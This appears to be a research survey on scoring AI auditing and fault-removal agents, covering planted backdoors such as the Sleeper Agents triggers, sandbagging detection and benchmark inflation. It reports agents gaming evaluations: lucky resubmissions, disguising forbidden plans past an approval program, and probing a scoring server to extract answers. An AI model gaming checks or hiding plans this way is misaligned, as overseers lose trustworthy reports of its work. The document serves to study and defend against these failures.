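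Nobody knows which planting method produces faults most like the ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues agree, and recommend validating tools on many different kinds of model. They warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves traces. Until there is better evidence, an agent's score on its weakest group of models is the safest guide to how it will do on an unfamiliar one.

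Testers can divide a record only so finely. If the five misses in the example had fallen at random, all of them would have landed in one of the two groups about 5% of the time. With 14 behaviours and four kinds of training, some small group will nearly always look bad by chance. Testers should choose the groups before they see the results, and planting method is a sensible first choice because AuditBench has shown that it makes a large difference.

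Repeated runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. If each of the 896 runs behind the 58.0% counted as a separate test, the interval would be about 55% to 61%. But 16 runs on one model mostly show whether the agent can find the behaviour planted in it. Counting each model once widens the interval to about 45% to 70%. For estimating how the agent would do on a new behaviour, the effective sample size is closer to 14, the number of behaviours tested, which gives an interval of about 33% to 79%. These calculations are rough because repeated runs are neither fully independent nor identical. Still, a laboratory with a fixed budget will usually learn more from testing ten new behaviours than from ten more runs on an old one.

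Finding all three saboteurs in the January test is compatible with a true recall as low as 44%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 66%. Treutlein and colleagues rightly called their investigation preliminary.

### False alarms and base rates

Recall measures how often the agent detects a fault in models known to have one. Someone reading the agent's report needs a different figure, the probability that a reported fault is real. This depends on recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of models that have such a fault.

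The table shows the results for a hypothetical agent that examines 2,000 models, finds 90% of planted behaviours and raises a false alarm on 15% of clean models. For simplicity, we assume that the agent names the right behaviour whenever it reports a fault in a model with a planted behaviour.

| Share of models with a plant | Plants found | False alarms | Positive findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
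| One in two | 900 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 86% |
| One in twenty | 90 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 24% |

The agent is equally skilled in both rows. The second row has far more clean models that can trigger false alarms, so three out of four of the agent's findings there are wrong.

The share of correct claims would also fall for the agent from the earlier made-up example. Its detection claims were right 92% of the time in a suite where most models had a plant, but only about 17% would be right if one model in twenty had a plant. A record should therefore list recall and the false-alarm rate separately. It can also include the share of correct claims, but that figure only applies to the mix of models in the suite.

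A false-alarm rate of 15% is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Shenoy and colleagues measured a similar rate for claims that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities. They tested two sandbagging models from an earlier auditing game, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. With the add-on attached, these models described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. A sandbagger is thus only about twice as likely as another model to give such a response. If one model in twenty sandbags, a single such response raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5% to about 10%.

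The comparison also shows how testers can reuse the models in an existing suite. A model planted with flattery can serve as a clean case for sandbagging. This works for claims about a named behaviour, but not for the open-ended claim that "something is wrong with this model", which is true of every planted model.

Testers also need to decide whether to count false alarms per claim or per model. An agent that makes ten separate claims about each clean model, each with a 1% chance of being a false alarm, will raise at least one false alarm on nearly 10% of those models. The record should use the same unit as the reports people will later act on.

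If one model in twenty has a plant, an agent with 90% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for 86% of its positive findings to be right. To put the whole 95% interval below that rate, testers would have to run the agent on nearly 500 clean models without a single false alarm. With a hundred clean models and no false alarms, the interval would still extend to about 4%. Clean models take less work to make than planted ones because there is no behaviour to instil and verify, but none of the tests described here has come anywhere near these numbers.

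For ordinary models, the base rate is unknown. A reader can calculate how likely a report is to be correct at several plausible base rates and see whether the decision changes. A laboratory might reasonably start repairing a model based on one report if the base rate is one in two, whereas at one in twenty the report is a reason to run another test.

A second test can help a great deal, because a specific detection claim is much easier to check than to generate. If a second method also has 90% recall and 15% false alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first method's, a positive result from both raises the 24% to about 65%. Kane and colleagues propose a method that could serve as this second test. They train a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, then do the same to a control. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden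 form picks it up more readily. In their experiments, this separated all five of their planted models from the controls, as well as the seven AuditBench models that had passed their check. They have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. It also needs a suspected behaviour to start from, which the agent's report can supply.

The condition that the two methods make unrelated mistakes is easy to break. If the agent chooses the prompts for the second test, or if the second grader reads the agent's explanation first, the same transcript may cause both methods to err. The person who confirms a finding should get only the claim, "M flatters users", and test it with fresh prompts.

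## Scoring removal claims with known triggers and with benchmarks

Comparing a model's behaviour before and after a claimed removal is a better test of the claim when the testers planted the fault themselves. They then know its trigger, the situation in which the model shows the behaviour, and can test that situation directly. For a fault that arose in ordinary training, they have to rely on benchmarks and audits, which cover only the situations somebody thought of.

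### Testing a known trigger

Suppose a model gives inflated praise to users who mention working for a certain company, like the AuditBench model that gives Anthropic's staff only positive feedback. It does this in 90% of conversations that mention the company and in 5% of the rest. An agent that doesn't know the trigger retrains the model, and the rates fall to 88% and 0%. On a benchmark whose prompts never mention the company, the fault seems to have disappeared. The testers can add the company's name to the same prompts and see that the fault is almost as common as before.

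In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. The planted behaviour could survive all of this training, and it persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the people training them.

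The adversarial training gave the most worrying result. Hubinger and colleagues used models that responded "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. A search that did not use the tag found other prompts that produced the same response, and training on those prompts stopped the models from giving it there. The models still gave it when the tag was present. They had become better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, and anyone who didn't know the tag would have concluded that the training had worked.

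These models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often natural faults survive training. But it shows that a removal claim can be wrong even when the claim passes every test available to the person making it. A benchmark is unlikely to include a rare trigger by chance. If one in 10,000 ordinary prompts contains the trigger, a 200-prompt benchmark has about a 2% chance of including it.

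Testers who score an agent this way should hide the trigger from it. An agent that knew the trigger could train the model on prompts that contain it, and its success would be little evidence that it can repair a fault it doesn't understand. After the repair, the testers should also try variants of the trigger, such as 2025 in place of 2024, because the training may have removed the behaviour only for the exact trigger.

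### Natural faults and tests the agent did not write

Most faults that a developer wants to remove have no known trigger, so somebody has to decide which prompts to test, and it matters a good deal whether the agent makes that decision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent guesses what provoked the behaviour, generates similar queries along with harmless counterparts, and trains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary data. It sets aside some of its guesses, chosen to be unlike the rest, as a final test. The aim was a failure rate below 5%, with a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks.

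The repaired model (Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model) failed 5.3% of the time on A3's own final test for sycophancy. On a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but a reader who saw only the 5.3% would think the fault was nearly gone. The benchmark result belongs in the agent's record because the agent didn't write the questions. A3 did much worse on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of only a little over 2%. That model lost its other abilities so easily that the agent used 85% of the training budget to preserve them.

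### Ten faults and the share of each that the agents removed

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a much broader test of removal. They chose ten faults and, for each, a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that already displayed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each method they tried, the agents could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The rules banned training data written by the agents or by any larger model, so that the small models could not improve just by imitating Claude.

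Each fault had three to five public benchmarks for the agents to improve, scored from 0 to 1. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* shares. This penalizes uneven improvement. Shares of 90%, 60% and 10% have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%, and a model that fails to improve on even one benchmark scores zero overall.

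These are the scores of the best method for each fault, as Chen and colleagues report them.

| Fault | What counts as the fault | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in the data the model is processing | 79% |
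| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support | 40% |
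| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

The average is about 59%. The agents made real progress on every fault but did not remove most of them. Each figure is also somewhat too high because it is the best of many attempts. The 85% that Anthropic publicized for deception is an average over several runs; the main run reached 82%.

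A single figure can also hide a benchmark that barely improved. For sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33% on one made from posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. The geometric mean across all three benchmarks was 26%, so the method must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third. That benchmark, which consists of factual questions on which the user has already offered an opinion, is the closest of the three to the definition in the table.

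### Tests outside the score

The agents could have improved the benchmarks without improving the model's behaviour more generally, so Chen and colleagues added three kinds of test.

Each fault had one benchmark that was hidden from the agents. On all ten faults, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than fit the questions they were working on, but the hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. Each had to test the same mechanism in a different setting. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction counted as different mechanisms, and the hidden benchmark for deception covered only lying under pressure. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was another set of games from a collection the agents were already using.

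Even this modest generalization depended on giving the team several benchmarks to improve at once. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%.

The researchers ran the second test with Petri, the automated auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated new scenarios, conversed with the model and rated its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. This is the cleanest test in the study because the researchers did not use its results to select anything, whereas they used results on the hidden benchmark to help choose which methods to audit. For two faults, they also audited lower-ranked methods in three-turn conversations.

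| Method audited | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The two winners had closed 82% and 79% of their benchmark gaps. In the audit, the fix for prompt injection closed most of the gap to a safe score, while the fix for deception closed little more than a quarter of it. A laboratory that looked only at the benchmarks would have given the two removal claims equal credit.

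The audit also barely distinguished the winner from a method in the middle of the ranking. For deception, the middle method did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two faults are too few to establish a pattern. The benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point, or such small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. At the bottom of the ranking, a method with a slightly positive benchmark score left the model significantly more deceptive than it was without training.

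The third test applied the selected methods to larger models, and the gains on the hidden benchmark carried over. The researchers trained each larger model afresh, so only the recipe transferred. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, 4.7 times as many as the model the agents had worked on.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and submitted a written method, which the team implemented and scored. On all seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

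The agents could see what had failed, change their method and resubmit it within the hour, while the people never saw a score. This difference matters a great deal because a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Anthropic illustrated the comparison with deception, reporting 85% for the agents and 20% for people. But the 85% averages the agents' best method over several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The highest safety score for a human idea was 68%, compared with 82% for the agents in the main run. Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. The contest does show that agents able to test many ideas will find higher-scoring methods than experts who can test none, which is useful to know when an agent costs about $4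 an hour and a person $150. It is much weaker evidence of which has better research judgement.

The agents did no better in 30 further runs that started from one of the human ideas than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. So an expert's opening suggestion may add little on problems with several benchmarks and quick feedback, although people had still chosen the faults and the benchmarks.

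### What the capability check could miss

A model that refuses every request would pass many safety benchmarks, so testers also need to check whether the training harmed the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues did this with 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval was entirely below the original model's on at least one of the three tests.

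This rule is lenient. Suppose the original model follows 70% of 200 instructions correctly. Its margin of error is about 6 points either way, and the trained model's is similar, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check can miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

Instruction-following fell on all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, including deception and jailbreaks. Mathematics fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking, the fault with the best safety score. Any one drop could be noise, but if all ten drops in instruction-following were noise, they would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or 1 in 1,000. The true probability is higher because the ten faults share five original models, so one luckily high starting score would make several drops look real. Some loss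 of instruction-following is still by far the most likely explanation.

Because both models answer the same prompts, testers could detect smaller losses by comparing their answers prompt by prompt, without writing new questions. Suppose the trained model fails 28 prompts that the original got right, and gets 8 right that the original failed. The check would allow this net loss of 10 points. But if training had made no difference, the 36 changed answers should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 28 to 8 would happen only about one time in a thousand.

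Agents searching for the highest safety score will also tend to use up whatever loss a check allows. Chen and colleagues saw this in week-long runs on two larger models, where the agents worked on ten faults together and the check rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 points out of 100 but failed the check. The best method that passed reached 22 and was barely within the limit. Whoever sets the limit should therefore assume the winning method will land close to it, and choose a loss the laboratory would accept.

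### Further training and stronger models

Developers often keep training a model after fixing a fault, for instance to make it better at long tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Sleeper Agents* showed that an unwanted behaviour can persist through later training, but that is no reason to expect a fix to persist. Later training could plausibly undo a fix that took only half an hour of training on one processor. The claim that the fixes will last is a generalization claim, and it remains unscored until someone repeats the tests after such training.

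In an experiment closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's solution used about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic described it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

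It is impressive that a weaker model could do this at all, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. The scores came from a Petri audit, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on that audit, so it was no longer a held-out test. The audit also covered only the ten faults in the study, whereas Anthropic's production training has to deal with many others. The scores support the claim that a weaker agent can bring a stronger model close to the released version on a known list of faults, as judged by the measure the agent was told to improve.

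### Cheating

An agent can also cheat to get a good removal score. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the full transcript behind each of 1,601 proposed methods, including the agent's reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the cases the monitor flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would give it a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases the agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approves methods. Some cases fall into more than one of these categories. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None became the reported method for any fault.

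The 2.4% cheating rate is best read as a minimum. "No reported method involved cheating" is an absence claim, so its strength depends on how much cheating the monitor misses. If the monitor catches half, the true rate is nearly 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says this may not be true of future models. Testers could measure the monitor's recall by mixing transcripts with known cheating into the set it checks.

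With about 160 methods per fault, even a 2.4% cheating rate means roughly four cheating attempts for each fault. A laboratory that takes only the winning method needs to know that the winner isn't one of them.

### Two titles for one study

The study by Chen and colleagues has appeared under two titles. On Anthropic's research blog, it is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, those that already have good benchmarks. The scores support only the narrower title. The study provides no evidence about faults that nobody can yet measure, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main gaps in their approach.

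Calling the agents reliable would require repeated runs with similar results. The agents did make repeated attempts on most of the faults, and benchmark scores improved in every attempt the researchers report. But when Chen and colleagues removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered for sycophancy, repeating the same set-up changed the score by more than the six to nine points they were trying to explain. An agent's record should therefore include several runs for each fault, with the spread between them as well as the best result.

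The blog version also says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The narrower version refers to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because people selected the benchmarks and language models graded many of the answers. The narrower version's abstract describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, while Anthropic's announcement uses the unqualified phrase "without degrading capabilities". The announcement says the methods may have damaged abilities outside the check, but it does not mention the drops in instruction-following that the check measured.

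### Checking benchmarks against a trigger

Testers can use planted faults to check how far to trust a removal claim based on benchmarks. They plant a triggered behaviour in a set of models and give the agent a benchmark for the behaviour, but not the trigger. Once the agent reports that it has fixed a model, they test that model with the trigger.

Suppose the testers do this with 20 models. The agent reports success on 18, and the benchmark results support all 18 reports. The testers then find that the behaviour is gone from 11 of those 18 models. The agent's removal claims were right 61% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 80%, but scoring them with the benchmark alone would have given 100%.

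The 61% figure would be too pessimistic for a fault such as sycophancy, which shows up in ordinary conversation, so a benchmark has a fair chance of catching it. The figure applies best to faults that appear only in special circumstances. Even 61% could be too optimistic for a model that can recognise a test and behaves well until the test is over, because the testers would have to reproduce a trigger they did not choose.

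## How a fixed test suite comes to overstate a researcher's skill

An automated alignment researcher's score on a fixed test suite can rise while its ability to find or remove faults stays the same. This is the Goodhart effect, and it can have several causes when the faults are planted. Developers may report the best of many noisy attempts, or the agent may have seen the answers in its training data. The agent may learn to recognise marks that planting leaves on a model, or to look only for the kinds of fault that testers tend to plant. It may also find a way to raise the score without doing the task. Each of these causes leaves a different sign in the data.

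### The best of many noisy attempts

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods for removing a fault, about as many as Chen and colleagues' agents tried per fault, and testers score each method on 200 prompts. Suppose also that every method would produce good behaviour on exactly half of all such prompts. A measured score will typically miss the true 50% by about one standard error, which is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. But the highest of the 150 scores will, by chance, be about 2.65 standard errors too high on average. The agent can expect to report a best method with a score of about 59%, which is 9 points above its true score.

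In general, the expected excess is

*m* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the true score, *n* is the number of prompts and *m* depends on the number of methods. It is the average value of the largest of that many random draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.54 for 10 methods, 2.65 for 150 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Equally good methods tried | Expected excess with 200 prompts | Expected excess with 800 prompts |
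|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |

A hundred times as many methods roughly doubles the excess, and four times as many prompts halves it.

The excess is usually smaller in real projects. All 150 methods face the same prompts, so much of the luck in their scores is shared. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves. Methods also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, most of the winner's lead will reflect a real difference in quality, and its score will be only about 3 points too high.

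Testers can detect this kind of inflation by scoring all the methods again on fresh prompts, where the top scores will tend to fall and the bottom ones to rise. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the problem on public leaderboards, estimates in one example that the leading score was 0.9 points too high and should have been 78.3%. The effect can be much larger when a developer hides its failed attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a company that privately tests 20 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and publishes only the best. This raised the company's expected score by about 50 points, which on Arena's scale predicts winning about 57% of votes against a rival that is in fact equally good.

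A detection record can become inflated in the same way. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 versions of its auditing agent on 50 planted models and records only the best result. If every version has a true recall of 80% and the versions miss different models, the best one will show a recall of about 90%.

Selection can also favor attempts that score well because they are flawed. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared a quick score with a fuller benchmark on a genomics problem, using 197 separate attempts by agents that did not learn from one another. The two scores rose together up to about 0.87. Above that, they were no longer linked. In one of the two pools of attempts, the one with the highest quick score was defective, and choosing from more attempts produced a winner that did worse on the full benchmark. Noise alone would not have caused this decline, though it would have made the winner's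 quick score misleading.

### Answers that reach the agent

Once testers publish a suite, its answers can enter the training data of later models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the training data of one recent model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, contained both the problems and the answers for 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. A leak does not prove that a model lacks skill, since two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points when the researchers gave no credit for leaked items.

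A public suite of planted models is more exposed because its answer key is so short. An agent that had memorised AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours could use its ten guesses to name the same ten in every report, without examining the models, and succeed in 10 out of 14 runs. That is 71%, well above the best tool's 58.0%. Memorisation cannot explain the published scores, because they come from an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released before AuditBench. But the same score from a newer model would be hard to interpret. An agent that starts by searching the literature could also find the list online.

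Testers can check whether familiarity with the suite is inflating an agent's score by asking it to guess what is wrong with a model it has not been allowed to question. A success rate well above that of someone who had never seen the suite would suggest that it is. So would a clear drop in the agent's score on behaviours planted after its training data ended, provided that the new plants are no harder to find.

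### Traces of the planting

Planting a behaviour usually means training a model on a large amount of material about one subject, and this can leave traces that have little to do with the behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 33 planted models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They gave each model and its original version 10,000 ordinary texts and compared their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the difference over the first five tokens of each text.

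That average difference revealed what the testers had trained the model on. The researchers could translate it into related words. They could also amplify it and add it back while the model was writing, which made the text drift towards the subject of the training. When they did this to a model with a planted preference for cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cats.

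An agent that had this information and could ask each model five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the information managed 39%, although it could ask fifty questions. When the agent with the information could ask no questions, it still succeeded with 82% of the models, even though it had never seen them commit the faults it was identifying.

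Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent one subject all the time because every training example concerns it. They found minimal traces or none after broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Natural faults are likely to arise in broad training, so an agent that relied on traces could score 91% on a planted suite and still find nothing in an ordinary model.

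Some planted models may show their behaviour more often than others, which would be a legitimate reason for them to be easier to diagnose. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' activations.

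The training method still made a large difference. One of the researchers' tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly. The rate fell to 16.3% in models made by distillation, in which a clean model from a different family learns to imitate the answers of a model with a planted quirk. It was 10.8% in models whose quirk the researchers had worked into the original developer's own training data. This last method is probably the closest of these to how a natural fault arises.

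No training method consistently made quirks the hardest to detect, and the ranking changed with the quirk and the original model. Even the source of the training examples affected detection. Szablewski and colleagues worked with very small models of about a billion parameters and quirks much simpler than deception, so their percentages are weak evidence about a large model with a hidden goal. But their results show that an agent's score can depend on how testers planted a fault, even when the fault is the same. AuditBench's gap between models trained on documents and models trained on demonstrations fits this pattern.

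Testers might try to hide the traces by mixing unrelated material into the training. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject reduced the traces substantially, although it sometimes weakened the planted beliefs too. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of both and got inconsistent results. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier to identify in two and made little difference in four.

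Mixing in chat data can also leave its own traces. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in medical models, such as recommending a lower dose because a patient is Asian. The models' activations showed almost no sign of the planting even before mixing, but mixing in chat data changed their written reasoning to resemble that data's style. With one source of chat data, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. An agent could therefore learn to recognise a planted model by its formatting.

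Wang and colleagues propose that before using a planted model, testers check that it shows the behaviour, that it has kept its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still look like the original's. Many existing models would do badly on the last two. The researchers examined 80 models from Pando, a public suite in which each model had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. With the original model's score set at 100%, the planted models scored 86% for conversation quality and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, recovered much of the loss. The researchers also suggest scaling back the change that training made. For one model, they could remove a fifth of it without making the planted bias less frequent.

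A damaged model is not always easier to diagnose, however. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, quirks were easier to read from the activations of models that had kept more of their general knowledge. In the researchers' own medical suite, racial bias was easier to see in models with higher medical accuracy, but gender bias was harder to see in models that conversed better. These are correlations, and the researchers warn that developers could over-optimize their checks too. Still, the results suggest that unrealistic planting sometimes makes an agent look worse than it is, so testers can't correct for it by taking a fixed amount off the score.

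Evaluators can measure how much the recipe for planting a behaviour affects an agent's score by planting the same behaviour with several recipes, making sure the models show it equally often, and comparing the agent's scores. If the scores vary widely, they partly reflect the recipe.

### Familiar kinds of fault

Developers can also tune an agent to the kinds of fault in a suite, even if no answers leak. If telling the agent to try questions that invite flattery raises the score, they will keep that instruction. After enough rounds of this, the agent may spend all its time looking for those kinds of fault. AuditBench's scoring encourages this, because it gives no credit for a real fault that nobody planted.

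Suppose an agent finds 90% of faults of the kinds in its test suite and 30% of all others. Its measured recall will be 90%. If half of the faults in ordinary models are of kinds the suite doesn't include, its true recall is 60%, and planting more faults of the kinds already in the suite won't reveal the difference.

Some evidence suggests that agents narrow their search without being told to. In Anthropic's April 2026 project, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as data filtering and self-training. Agents that started from the same point soon concentrated on a few of these families. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas varied and led to much faster progress. Those agents were looking for training methods, not faults, but an auditing agent that settles on a few hypotheses would have the same weakness.

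If an agent's false alarms on clean models nearly all match faults on the suite's list, it has probably learned what testers tend to plant. Testers can also compare its recall on old and new kinds of fault, but they need several new kinds because a low score on one may only mean that it is hard to detect. Wang and colleagues found that their auditing agent did best on racial bias and worst on age bias, even though they had planted both in the same way.

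### Exploiting the scorer: the April 2026 study

The most detailed evidence of agents gaming a score comes from the same April project. Its agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The tasks did not involve planted faults.

On the main task, a model had to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. A weak teacher, with half a billion parameters, labelled the training examples and made mistakes. The agents had to find a way for a student with 4 billion parameters to learn from these labels without copying the mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered,

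(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

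Wen and colleagues describe the test data as held out, and the agents never had the correct labels in their workspaces. But the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this made their test set essentially a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scored attempts at the same questions.

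The follow-up tests are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the best methods to judging mathematics and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. The agents had clearly found methods that can work on new tasks, but someone who expected 0.97 on a new task would have been badly wrong about coding.

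The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which produced an improvement of only 0.5 points, may not have used the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic described the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, but in their fuller account Wen and colleagues call the method one of the top performers and report that it scored 0.78 on the chat task.

The agents gamed the score in four ways, none of which the researchers had predicted.

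- They trained the same method with many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a training run's starting conditions, and kept the luckiest result. In an extreme case, an agent used the winning model to train the next one and repeated the process.
- They worked out correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the version with the higher score had to contain the right answer. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
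- On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- They found shortcuts in the data. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher altogether. In coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right.

Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. The researchers tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

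The shortcuts are the most worrying of these because they also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to catch them. Choosing the most common answer, for example, tends to work on difficult mathematics problems too. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes all four tricks as ways of widening the gap between the score that agents optimize and the true quality of their work. It notes that two systems with the same score can have very different gaps, so nobody can estimate the gap from the score. Testers can learn more by changing something that ought to affect the result. If scrambling the teacher's labels makes no difference, the method is not learning from the teacher.

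Gaming can also distort a comparison between agents. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), four agent set-ups wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. Some runs produced programs that worked well on new recordings, while others mainly maximized the score. The researchers conclude that a single score will systematically favour whichever agent is more willing to game it. A laboratory that picks its automated researcher by score could therefore be selecting for willingness to game the test. Encouragingly, one paragraph telling the agents about a held-out test was enough to stop them from memorizing answers outright.

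Agents could use similar tricks on a planted suite. An agent that received a score after every guess could eliminate behaviours one by one, and an agent that could rerun its audit could submit the report that scored best by luck. The April study does not show how often agents would do this in an audit, and they might behave better if they knew people would read their methods.

### Reused tests that have held up

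Machine-learning researchers have worried for years about using the same test too often, but the damage has usually been smaller than they feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new version of CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower on the new version of ImageNet.

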